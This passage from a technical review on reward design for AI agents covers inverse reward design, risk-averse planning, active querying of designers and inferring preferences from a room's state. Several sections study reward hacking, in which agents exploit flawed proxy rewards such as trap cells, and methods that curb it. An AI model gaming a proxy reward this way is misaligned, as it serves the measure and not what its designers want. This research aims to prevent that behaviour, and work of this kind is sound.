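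All the robots did worse with the classifier. It has no label for lava, so it labels each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and one false target is enough to attract the literal robot. If a map has ten lava cells and each has a one in ten chance of being labelled a target, the chance of at least one false target is 65 percent. The IRD robot has a different problem, because it reasons about linear rewards on the raw numbers, but the behavior it has to explain came from a reward on labels, which no weighted sum of those numbers reproduces exactly. It has to find weights that roughly match the behavior and also work out how uncertain they are. The first task is much easier with the linear formula, because the proxy is already a weighted sum.

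No person designed a reward in these experiments. A program picked the proxy at random in the simple conditions, and the researchers set the numbers themselves in the harder ones. The experiments therefore show that cautious planning works once the robot has a suitable posterior, but not whether IRD's assumptions about designers hold for real ones. The measure also favors caution, because a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. Everything unfamiliar on the test maps was bad, so in the side-effect condition a rule against touching anything absent from training would probably have done as well as IRD. The linear-formula condition is better evidence, because there the robot has to work out from 50 noisy numbers that something is unfamiliar.

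### Avoiding gold as well as lava

The main objection to planning this way is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise it themselves, with the example of a giant pot of gold. If candidate D were right, the "lava" route would be worth +4, but a robot that looks only at the worst case ignores this possibility. It would still do so if D were more probable, as long as B remained on the list.

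They reply that the robot should use its posterior to ask the designer. In the example, if the designer told the robot whether she minds lava, it would take the detour under B and the lava route under A or C, for an expected reward of −2.40. That is 0.94 better than the average-reward plan and 1.60 better than the cautious one, so asking is worthwhile unless it reduces the reward by more than the gain.

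Hadfield-Menell proves something similar in his dissertation. If the person always decides correctly, a robot that proposes an action and waits for approval never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result doesn't extend to people who make mistakes. His counterexample is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it has a fairly clear idea of what it should do and the child doesn't. A robot also can't always wait for an answer, so it still needs a way to act in the meantime that is less one-sided than planning for the worst case.

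### Mixing caution with the average

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object to worst-case planning on the same grounds, and give the example of IRD avoiding red floor that might be lava. They think the right amount of caution depends on the job. A driverless car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner needs little caution around an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

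Their method, BROIL, scores a plan by a mixture:

score = λ × average reward + (1 − λ) × average over the worst cases

With λ = 1 the robot plans for the average outcome, and with λ = 0 it considers only the bad outcomes. The average of those bad outcomes is called *conditional value at risk* in finance. If the user sets the cut-off at 95 percent, it is the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes. In the lava example, this average is −6 for the lava route, and the robot goes around the lava unless λ is above about 0.75.

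Unlike the strict worst case, conditional value at risk depends on how probable the bad candidates are. If B had a probability of only 1 percent, the worst 5 percent of outcomes for the lava route would be one part −6 and four parts −1, averaging −2. The robot would then cross even with λ = 0, whereas a strict worst-case planner would still go round.

In one experiment, a factory can replace machine parts at a fairly predictable cost or leave them alone, which is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The plan that maximizes average reward never replaces anything. The fully cautious plan always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ produce plans between these two, which give up a little average reward for a large reduction in the worst losses.

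The reference-point problem also appears in another experiment. A demonstrator walks to an exit over white cells and avoids red ones, and the robot has to start from a part of the grid that the demonstration doesn't cover. Consider two robots with the same posterior and the same aversion to risk (λ = 0). The robot that scores plans by their total reward takes a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells may carry penalties too and the shortcut crosses fewer of them. The robot that scores plans relative to the demonstrator's reward avoids red cells, because entering one would set it apart from the demonstrator.

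Like IRD, BROIL uses a distribution over possible true rewards, and it can use one that IRD produced. In these experiments, however, the distribution came from assumed costs or from a demonstration. BROIL does not use the training environment when planning, so that environment matters only if the posterior already accounts for it. The original version also needs a known environment with finitely many states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) removes that restriction by improving the policy in small steps, which also works with continuous actions and unknown dynamics.

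*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more recent example that closely resembles the lava choice. A robot that has learned from demonstrations can reach its goal faster by crossing a tile whose reward it doesn't know. When it plans for the average reward, it values the shortcut at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2. If it maximises the mean minus two standard deviations instead, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the robot goes round.

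Standard deviation is a crude measure of danger, though. In the lava example, the same rule would score the lava route at −8.3, which is lower than the reward any candidate gives it. Adding candidate D would raise the route's average reward to −1 but lower its score to −9.0, because the rule counts a possible pot of gold as added risk.

### Planning without a posterior

Two papers from 2026 also propose cautious behavior, but without inferring the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a proxy reward and a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving that is safe enough to serve as a baseline. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a certain correlation, ρ, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The machine then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward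 across all reward functions that have that correlation with the proxy.

This gives a guarantee that IRD lacks. If the assumption holds and the new policy visits nothing that the reference policy never visits, its improvement in true reward is at least

ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the new policy's gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how much its pattern of visits differs from the reference policy's. Both the gain and the guarantee are in standard deviations of reward. Suppose P = 2 and χ² = 9. If ρ is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.83. If ρ is 0.4, the guarantee falls to −1.25, so the true reward could drop even though the proxy reward rises.

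Where the reference policy never goes, the correlation places no limit on the true reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. This would apply to lava if the reference policy had never touched it. The reference policy thus partly fills the role of IRD's training environment, but it shows only what happened, not what else was possible. If the training environment contained lava and the designer chose a proxy that avoided it, IRD can infer that she dislikes lava. Liu and colleagues' method treats lava that the reference policy avoided the same as lava that was never there.

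In practice, a neural network estimates whether the machine has reached unfamiliar states. An earlier method, which penalises departures from the reference policy, still visited some states that the reference policy never visited. Liu and colleagues found that training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. They tested their own method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, tomato watering and language-model training. It generally had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. They had no principled way to choose ρ, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

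Liu and colleagues also have a less pessimistic version, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out many far-fetched rewards, but it can also rule out a preference that someone forgot to mention. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits political costs, which have the same weight as infections in the true reward. When they evaluated the policies on the true reward's features, including those missing from the proxy, the feature-based version lost some of its advantage, while the general version was hardly affected.

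Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses even less of IRD, with no distribution over true rewards and no record of what the designer had in mind. The machine keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and several annotators rate the rewards. It then divides the average estimate by a number that grows with disagreement among the estimates or among the annotators.

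Singha tested this on grids with traps that give an observed reward of 4 each time the agent enters them but are bad according to the true objective. On the largest grid, a standard learning agent made 4,289.5 trap visits over the last 100 episodes, while the discounting agent made 274, a reduction of 93.6 percent. The discounting agent's average observed reward was 1.23, against 165.87 for the standard agent. Most of that drop is reward from the traps, which it was right to give up. But reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and step penalties subtract at most 8 per episode, so an agent that always reached the goal would have averaged at least 2. The discounting agent therefore seems to have avoided traps partly by failing to finish the task.

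A comparison on the smallest grid supports acting on uncertainty. The standard agent hit the trap 16.2 times. Agents that estimated the uncertainty but ignored it when choosing actions hit the trap 13.5 to 14.8 times, while agents using the full method, which took the uncertainty into account, hit it about zero times.

Division also has a reference-point problem, because it makes a negative value less negative. With Singha's settings, and the spread of the posterior as the measure of disagreement, the lava route would improve from −3.34 to about −0.96 while the detour stayed at −4, and the robot would cross the lava because it was unsure about it. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers an action's score assumes that the action's value is positive.

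The annotators were simulated too, and one annotator's ratings were five times as noisy on the traps as elsewhere, so the machine was warned exactly where the traps were. Real annotators who had all forgotten about lava might well agree with one another, and the five value estimates could also converge once the agent had crossed the lava often enough. An IRD robot would still have reason to doubt the reward, because its inference takes into account that the training environment had no lava.

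## Can designers reveal more by making more choices?

A designer who writes one reward for one environment has made a single choice, and the robot can learn from it only what the choice depended on. In the lava example, her choice of the dirt proxy cut candidate C to 6 percent but left A and B level. More choices can separate them. The IRD likelihood applies to each choice, and if the designer makes each one afresh, guided only by what she wants and the environment in front of her, the robot can multiply the likelihoods:

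P(w | all proxies and environments) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy₁ | w, environment₁) × P(proxy₂ | w, environment₂) × …

Suppose she also writes a reward for a second map, where the robot can take either the four-step dirt detour or the shortcut across lava, and she picks the proxy that produces the detour. With one proxy per route and β = 1, she would pick that proxy 88 percent of the time under B but only 5 percent under A or C. After the robot multiplies these figures by the ones from the first map and rescales, B has a probability of 0.94, A has 0.05 and C has less than 0.01.

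The second choice was informative because the second map had lava on it, and somebody had to put it there.

### A separate reward for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, proposed multiplying the likelihoods mainly to save work. Engineers usually tune a single reward until it works in all their test environments, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Their method lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and the robot looks for weights that account for all of them. The separate rewards don't have to agree, because IRD uses only the routes they produce. A designer can write −1 for dirt and −3 for grass on one map, and −10 and −20 on the next.

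In Ratner and colleagues' first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set terrain weights for five gridworld maps, once map by map and once with a single reward for all five. The researchers then measured *regret* on 100 new maps, meaning how much true reward the robot lost compared with the best possible plan. In the second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Across the two studies, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 percent less time on average and led to 69.8 percent less regret than designing a single reward for all of them.

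Participants saw the path that the true reward produces and looked for weights that would reproduce it, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. Ratner and colleagues could therefore measure regret against a known true reward, but nobody could forget the vase, because the path they were copying already took it into account. In the gridworld study, everyone did the separate condition first, so practice should have helped the single-reward condition and tiredness should have hurt it. Separate design still did better in the arm study, which varied the order.

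Designing a separate reward for each map also worked better than designing a single reward when Ratner and colleagues ran IRD on the single reward, multiplying likelihoods across the maps in the same way. In principle, a single reward that produced the right route on all five maps would lead to much the same posterior as five separate rewards that each produced the right route on their own map. The advantage therefore probably comes from designers getting the route right more often when they deal with one map at a time.

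This fits the cases where separate design has less of an advantage. Ratner and colleagues recruited another 240 people for variations on the gridworld study, and the average reduction fell to 25.7 percent for time and 43.6 percent for regret. The two methods did about equally well when every map contained all five terrains, since the designer then has to balance everything at once with either method, and when each map had only two, which makes the trade-offs trivial. Separate design saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. When few rewards would produce the desired route on a given map, the reduction in regret was no longer significant, because each map was hard in itself.

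### Comparing inferior flights

A designer can also make more choices within one environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* breaks the design process into a series of questions. In each one, the designer picks the best of a few reward functions that the machine selected.

The paper's example is a program that books flights for Alice. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a weight of −1 per dollar, and the program picks a $6 flight when she would rather have the $7 nonstop one. She adds a weight of −5 for stops, the program switches to the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. Later it buys her a cheap overnight flight, because she forgot to mention those. The following details would fit this story:

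| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | 8 + 5 = 13 |

The $7 flight is the best of the three even though it is overnight, so her omission does no harm here. From her reward, the machine can infer that avoiding a stop is worth more than $1 to her, or she would have wanted the $6 flight. It can also infer that avoiding an overnight flight is worth less to her than avoiding a stop and saving $1, or she would have wanted the $8 flight. Both conclusions are compatible with her not minding overnight flights at all.

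The machine now offers Alice two rewards that ignore stops. One depends only on price and leads to the $6 flight. The other also subtracts 3 for flying overnight and leads to the $8 flight. Alice wants neither flight, but she chooses the second reward because the $8 flight is less bad. Since both flights have one stop, the machine can infer that flying overnight bothers her more than paying an extra $2.

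Suppose the machine is given that a stop costs her $5, and it assigns equal probability to flying overnight costing her $3 or nothing. With β = 1, her original choice among the three flights lowers the probability of the $3 hypothesis from 50 to 49 percent. Her answer to the question raises it to 85 percent.

The machine looks for such questions by calculating their *expected information gain*:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty about her answer if the machine knew w

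The first term favours questions whose answers the machine can't predict, and the second removes those that are unpredictable only because Alice would find them hard to answer. Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Starting from even odds, asking Alice about the two inferior flights yields about 0.30 bits, while asking her to choose among all three yields about 0.02.

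A *discrete query* is a short list of complete reward functions like these. The machine starts the list with a random reward and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the information gain. Short lists can reveal more in the long run because they make the designer rank options she would never choose from the full set. If she never makes mistakes, choosing the best of ten proxies has only ten possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can establish any of 3.6 million rankings.

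Complete reward functions can be hard to compare when they differ in many ways. In a *feature query*, the machine sets most of the weights and Alice sets the rest, perhaps with sliders that show her how the behavior changes. The machine might fix the weight on price at −1 and the weight on stops at 0, and let her set the weight on overnight flights. The program would switch from the $6 flight to the $8 one once she set the overnight penalty above 2. Any penalty above 2 has the same effect on these three flights, so the machine would need to ask other questions to find out that her real figure is 3.

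*Active Inverse Reward Design* tests this on two tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and walking around a grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. For the first answer, letting the designer choose from every available proxy, as in full IRD, worked better because it located the best behavior. After about five answers, queries offering only a few proxies led to lower regret in new environments, even if the designer repeated the full choice up to 20 times. These small queries were random, and selecting them for information gain helped further. Asking about simple linear rewards could recover a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features.

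The designers in these tests were simulated, and their answers followed the same Boltzmann-rational model, with the same β, that the machine used to interpret them. Real designers may make other kinds of mistakes. The simulated designers were also just as reliable when choosing from a long list as from a short one, which is unrealistic and probably makes full IRD look better than it would with real designers.

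The environment still limits what designers can learn, even with better questions. If none of the available flights were overnight, Alice's answers would reveal nothing about whether she minds flying overnight.

### Letting the machine choose the environment

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the machine choose the environment as well. Designers of driverless cars revise their rewards whenever a car behaves badly in a new situation, often after deployment. He and Dragan want the machine to find those situations first.

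The designer starts with a reward for a few environments, and the robot computes a posterior over the true weights. It then draws candidate environments from a large pool and scores each one:

value of an environment = uncertainty about w now − expected uncertainty about w after seeing the designer's reward for it

The robot shows the designer the environment with the highest score and the behavior her current reward would produce there. She either revises her reward so that it works in all the environments so far or writes a separate one for the new environment, as in Ratner and colleagues' method. The robot updates the posterior and proposes another environment.

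An environment scores well if plausible rewards lead to different behavior there. Suppose the robot has seen only the designer's choice between dirt and grass. Another choice between the same two routes would be worth about 0.12 bits, mostly because it might correct an earlier mistake. The map with the lava shortcut is worth about 0.60 bits, because the best route crosses the lava under reward A and goes around it under reward B. The robot would therefore propose the lava map, even though nobody has told it that lava matters.

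This lets the method reach features that were absent from training, which active IRD cannot do. It still needs a pool of environments that includes lava, and He and Dragan note that it works best if the pool covers everything the robot will meet after deployment. The robot also needs a feature for lava. If it has none, the designer can add one when she sees the robot drive into lava, and the robot then reinterprets all her earlier rewards with the extra weight. But a robot that can't tell lava from dirt has no basis for proposing a map with lava, so she would see one only by luck.

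He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The pool contained about 274,000 arrangements of these obstacles. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret on new roads than proposing environments at random or proposing those with obstacles closest to the car. The designer has often already dealt with the problems in crowded scenes, even though they look difficult. One informative proposal was a fairly empty road where the current reward made the car crash.

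They also asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for how they themselves would like the car to drive. There was no known true reward to compare with, so He and Dragan counted instances of seven kinds of bad behavior, including collisions, leaving the road and driving too fast. Their method led to the fewest instances on average. Some of its proposals also exposed behavior outside those seven kinds, such as narrowly missing another car. The study was small, and the experts all came from He and Dragan's own institution, but they had to draw on their own preferences instead of copying a path.

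The search requires a lot of computation. For each proposal, He and Dragan's program considered 500 possible sets of weights in 64 candidate environments. Solving the resulting 32,000 planning problems took about four minutes, even in this simple simulator.

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare two routes instead of writing a reward. Their program searches for informative environments by, for example, rearranging the objects on a table or changing the surfaces of streets. In each environment, it plans the best route for each of several plausible sets of weights, then looks for the pair of routes whose comparison would be most informative.

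In a study by Tung and colleagues, 25 people answered six such questions per task. The researchers had told them what to prefer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The median correlation between the learned and the true reward was 0.97 for carrying coffee across a table and 0.78 for navigating streets. With random routes in random environments, it was 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Another method, which stayed in one environment, reached 0.51 and 0.38.

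### How many environments does it take?

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. On a map with only dirt and grass, the feature totals of any two routes can differ only in dirt and grass. If two routes in another environment differ in a way that no combination of these differences can reproduce, such as in how much lava they cross, then some wrong set of weights agrees with all the feedback the first environment could provide but gets a comparison in the second wrong.

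The proof constructs such weights by changing the weights in a direction that affects no comparison in the first environment, far enough to reverse a comparison in the second. In the lava example, this means changing the weight on lava. The theorem also applies to features that are present but always occur together. If every route on a map has as many gravel steps as grass steps, feedback there can reveal the sum of the two weights but not the individual weights.

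Their algorithm tries to cover all the distinguishable comparisons with as few environments as possible. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new comparisons, then selects individual pieces of feedback the same way. They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated layouts, keeping ten from each set for evaluation. Depending on the task and the type of feedback, it needed about 4 to 12 layouts on average, and the learned rewards had zero or nearly zero regret on layouts it had never used. The same amount of feedback spread at random did worse.

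This is *machine teaching*, in which the teacher already knows the true weights and chooses examples to convey them. A designer who knew the weights would not need the method, so the results mostly show how few environments could be enough if someone picked the right ones. He and Dragan's robot has to pick environments without knowing the true weights.

Larian and colleagues also find that when feedback is scarce, demonstrations narrow down the weights fastest, because each one implies that the chosen route beats all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons reveal more, because they can also rank bad routes against each other. Asking Alice about the two inferior flights has the same advantage over asking for her favourite.

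### Finding the features

All these methods start with a list of features, so somebody has to think of including lava or overnight flights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for non-experts, who list their objectives and ask why each one matters until they reach something they care about for its own sake. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to saving time, which the machine can measure as the trip's duration. Asking why can also reveal objectives that were missing from the original description.

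The weights then come from answers to "would you rather" questions about invented outcomes. Each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possibilities, and the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ increases with the precision required. Shi and Knox describe the procedure and its mathematics but report no experiments.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use language models to list the features. One model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and together they turn a short description of the task into measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might include the number of critically ill people, the strictness of the lockdown and hospital capacity. The weights come from preferences between imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features.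 These outcomes don't have to occur in any particular environment, so the method can elicit preferences about features that don't vary in training.

In some of the tests, a language model stated the preferences based on a realistic description of someone's goals. For one goal in a simulated insulin task, the learned reward's ranking of outcomes had a correlation of 0.85 with the true reward's ranking, compared with 0.27 when a model wrote the reward directly from the same description. The method usually did better in these tests, though it did worse for one traffic goal. No people took part, and some of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible, so it is still unknown how well people could judge them.

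### Does an answered question still count as unstated?

When Alice chooses the $8 flight over the $6 one, the machine infers that she dislikes flying overnight without her saying so, much as it might from watching her book a ticket. If it instead gives her a slider labelled "overnight flights", she states the preference herself, and the machine has only reminded her of it. In both cases, the preference was unstated until the machine prompted her, and she didn't have to think of it unaided. So it seems fair to count both as recovering a tacit constraint, provided Alice didn't have to tell the machine what to ask about.

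Reminding people of particular features can help a robot learn what they want, although it can also distort their answers. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot works out which features a person's earlier demonstrations left unclear, asks about those, and names them so that the person knows what to look at. In simulations, targeting these features improved the robot's performance after five questions by an average of 13 percent compared with standard questions. In a study with 12 people, both the targeting and the naming improved the learned reward.

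But in simulations where only one feature was unclear, naming it stopped helping after a few questions, and performance then declined. Someone who attends only to the named feature reveals whether it matters, but not how much it matters compared with other features. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over other factors. A designer who has just heard the word "lava" might also give lava more weight than she would in an ordinary choice between routes.

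Most of the user studies can't show whether a question brings up something a person has overlooked, because the participants already knew what they were supposed to want. Merker and colleagues told participants the task's four objectives. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, did the same, though its participants gave new demonstrations instead of answering questions. Tung and colleagues also gave instructions, and Ratner and colleagues showed the desired path. These studies measure how well a method conveys a known preference to a robot. He and Dragan's study with experts comes closest to testing whether a method can uncover a preference that someone has forgotten.

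Questions also take up people's time. In the living room with two hundred objects, the owner might mind any of four hundred possible changes. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, and it takes about 3.3 bits to place a weight in one of ten equally likely ranges. A robot that started out knowing none of the four hundred weights would need more than 1,300 answers to place them all, so it has to save its questions for what it can't learn another way.

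## How can an unbroken vase show what its owner wants?

A robot can avoid some of those questions by looking at the room it starts in, much as people do. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most people would immediately move more carefully, even though they have probably never been in that situation before and evolution can't have prepared them for it. They are careful because someone must have built the house of cards, and whoever went to that much trouble must have cared about it.

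Alice has to walk round her vase whenever she crosses the room, so keeping it whole takes effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov argue by elimination. If she had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it. If she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The remaining possibility is that she wants it intact.

### Counting trips

Suppose that an indifferent Alice would walk across the vase's spot on half of her trips, that a careful Alice would do so on 5 percent of them, and that crossing the spot always breaks the vase. The robot starts out thinking the two equally likely. The vase survives three trips with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 if she is indifferent and 0.95³ = 0.857 if she is careful, so

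P(careful | intact) = 0.857 / (0.857 + 0.125) ≈ 0.87

After ten trips the figure is about 0.998, because an indifferent person would have had only a one in a thousand chance of leaving the vase whole. If Alice had wanted the vase broken and crossed its spot on 95 percent of trips, it would have had a one in 8,000 chance of surviving three trips.

A broken vase is weaker evidence, and it becomes less informative with more trips, while an intact vase becomes more informative. If the robot finds the vase broken after three trips, the probability that Alice is careful falls to 0.14. After ten trips it falls only to 0.29, because even a careful person would have broken the vase by then 40 percent of the time.

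If the vase stands in a corner that none of Alice's routes pass, it survives whether or not she cares about it, so the probability that she does stays at 0.5. A hard-wearing carpet is similarly uninformative, because it looks the same whether Alice walks on it every day because she likes it or because it is on her way. A robot can learn more from a carpet that shows footprints. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a goal that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, they must have been avoiding it, and a robot can reasonably conclude that it should keep off too.

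An object is evidence of what its owner wants to the extent that it would probably look different if the owner wanted something else. Shah and Krasheninnikov make this point with a dusty vase. Vases get dusty without any effort from Alice, the owner, under almost any reward she might have, so the dust is no reason to think she values dust.

### Adding up the possible pasts

The 50 and 5 percent in this example were stipulated. *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), the algorithm that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2019, works out such figures from the reward weights and a model of how the room works. It assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot was switched on, and that the robot sees only the state at the end, s₀. The probability of that state is a sum over everything she could have done:

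P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(start) × Π [P(action | state, w) × P(next state | state, action)]

The sum runs over all pasts that end in s₀, and the product runs over the steps of each past. The first factor in the brackets describes Alice and the second describes the room.

For Alice, Shah and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model in its version for sequences of steps:

P(action | state, w) = exp(Q(state, action) − V(state))

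Q is the reward in the current state plus the expected V in the next state, and V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the available actions. Both depend on how many steps remain. There is no separate β, because doubling β would have the same effect as doubling all the weights.

This model comes from *maximum causal entropy* IRL. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that it treats a person as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The bonus gives every available action some probability, so a past that includes a clumsy step is less likely but still possible. "Causal" means that the randomness at each step depends only on what the person knows by then. A version that also counted the environment's randomness would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

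Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) had already summed over possible pasts in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*. They asked what an observer could learn about a commuter's taste in scenery from the length of her commute alone, and added up the probabilities of all the routes that would produce the observed length. The length summarizes the route she took, just as a final state summarizes the actions that led to it.

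A small version of the vase problem illustrates the sum. Alice makes three trips, and on each she can walk through the vase's spot or around it. Both routes are equally long. The vase starts intact, and the weight w applies to each trip that ends with it broken. There are eight possible pasts, and because nothing in the room happens by chance, the probability of each is proportional to exp(total reward).

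| When the vase breaks | Number of pasts | Total reward of each | Probability if w = 0 | Probability if w = −1 | Probability if w = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.544 | 0.846 |
| Third trip | 1 | w | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.115 |
| Second trip | 2 | 2w | 0.250 | 0.147 | 0.031 |
| First trip | 4 | 3w | 0.500 | 0.108 | 0.008 |

If Alice is indifferent to the vase, w = 0, and only one of her eight equally likely pasts leaves it whole. The robot finds the vase whole, so the first row gives the likelihood of each of the three weights. If w = 0 and w = −1 were the only candidates and had equal priors, the probability of w = −1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.81.

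*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* proposes a more direct reading, in which people choose the initial state itself from all possible states. The value of a state is then the unweighted average reward over the pasts that lead to it. In the example, an indifferent Alice would be as likely to choose the intact vase as the broken one, and the probability of w = −1 would rise only to 0.65. This calculation leaves out the difference between the seven ways to break the vase and the one way to preserve it. That difference provides much of the evidence about things that break easily and stay broken, which is a good reason to prefer RLSP's sum.

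### Adjusting the weights

With many features, the robot can't try out every set of weights. RLSP instead starts with some weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that makes the observed state more probable. That direction is the *gradient* of ln P(s₀ | w), which has one entry for each weight:

∇ ln P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past | s₀, w) × ∇ ln P(past | w)

The robot hasn't observed Alice's past, so it treats each past that could have led to the present state s₀ as a demonstration and computes the ordinary IRL gradient for it, ∇ ln P(past | w). It then averages these gradients, weighting each past by its probability given s₀ and the current weights.

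The gradient for one past is simple when actions have predictable results:

∇ ln P(past | w) = feature totals in that past − expected feature totals for a person with weights w

If the past contains more of a feature than the current weights predict for a person starting from the same place, the weight on that feature goes up, and if it contains less, the weight goes down. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving towards what the person must have done and away from what she would do with the current reward. If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, she will break it in a forward simulation, but the vase is intact in every past that leads to the present room, so the weight on broken vases falls.

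In the example, only one past is consistent with the intact vase, and in that past no trip ends with the vase broken. If Alice had w = 0, she would average 2.125 such trips, so the gradient there is −2.125. The gradient is −0.82 at w = −1 and −0.20 at w = −2.

A bigger penalty always makes the intact vase a little more probable, so on its own the algorithm would keep increasing the penalty for ever. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior on the weights, a bell curve that makes large values improbable. If the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the weight settles at about −0.92 with three trips and at −1.16 with ten. The difference is fairly small because a vase broken early incurs a larger total penalty when more trips follow, so a smaller penalty per trip is enough to explain Alice's care.

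RLSP produces a single best estimate of w, whereas inverse reward design produces a probability for each candidate. Shah and colleagues also describe a version that samples from the whole posterior. In their first experiments, they averaged these samples into one set of weights, but this version was slower and noisier, so they didn't pursue it. They note that the full posterior would be useful for risk-averse planning and for finding out which features to ask Alice about. With a single estimate, a weight of zero on the carpet could mean either that the robot knows she is indifferent to it or that the robot knows nothing about her preference.

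### Avoiding the list of all pasts

The number of possible pasts grows very quickly with the number of steps. With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences. Many of them pass through the same state at the same step, so *dynamic programming* makes the sum manageable by doing the calculation for that state once and reusing the result. With 1,000 states, each pass over the 20 steps covers 100,000 combinations of step, state and action.

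The robot first works backwards from the end. It computes Q and V for each state and step, which gives it Alice's policy under the current weights. It also computes F, the feature totals she can expect from each state onwards:

F(state) = f(state) + expected F(next state)

It then works forwards from the start and computes how likely Alice is to be in each state:

P(next state) = Σ P(state) × P(action | state, w) × P(next state | state, action)

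On the same forward pass it accumulates the gradient. Each action contributes

g = f(state) + expected F(next state) given the action − F(state)

which is the difference between the feature totals Alice could expect after choosing that action and those she could expect before choosing. In the example with w = 0, going round the vase contributes −0.875 on the first trip, −0.75 on the second and −0.5 on the third, which add up to the −2.125 above. The formula uses the expected next state instead of the one that occurred, so it doesn't attribute good luck to Alice's wishes.

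To add up these contributions over all pasts, the robot keeps a running total G for each state, which starts at zero:

G(next state) = Σ P(next state | state, action) × P(action | state, w) × [P(state) × g + G(state)]

The sum runs over the states and actions that could have come just before. At the end, the gradient is G(s₀) / P(s₀). The robot adds the gradient of the log prior to this, adjusts the weights and repeats the process with the new policy.

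RLSP uses P(next state | state, action) throughout and assumes it is known. The robot has to know that vases break when someone walks into them and don't mend themselves, and that apples don't get into baskets on their own. Mistakes about such facts can lead to confident errors. Suppose a cleaner replaces any broken vase overnight, and Alice has made only one trip since the last replacement. A robot that doesn't know about the cleaner counts all ten trips and gives "careful" a probability of 0.998, when the correct figure is 0.66. A robot that doesn't know dust settles by itself might conclude that Alice made an effort to put it there. A robot can't learn these facts from a single look at a room, so it has to get them elsewhere.

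It also needs sensible features. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the reward could be any function, the best explanation of s₀ might be a reward of 1 for that state and 0 for every other. That reward would give a moved cushion the same score as a smashed vase.

Some later work on household robots leaves out the simulation. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) collected arrangements of shelves, fridges and dressers from 72 people. Its system uses a language model to summarise how a person arranged things before, then places new objects to fit in with what is already there. It came closer to reproducing people's own arrangements than the other systems tested. For putting away groceries, a pattern in the arrangement may be all a robot needs. But a pattern doesn't show whether anyone worked to maintain it, since a room full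 of neglected, dusty vases can have a clear pattern too.

### Adding the inferred reward to the instruction

Alice has still asked the robot to go to the purple door, so it has two sets of weights to deal with. Shah and colleagues simply combine them:

w for planning = w inferred from the room + λ × w stated by Alice

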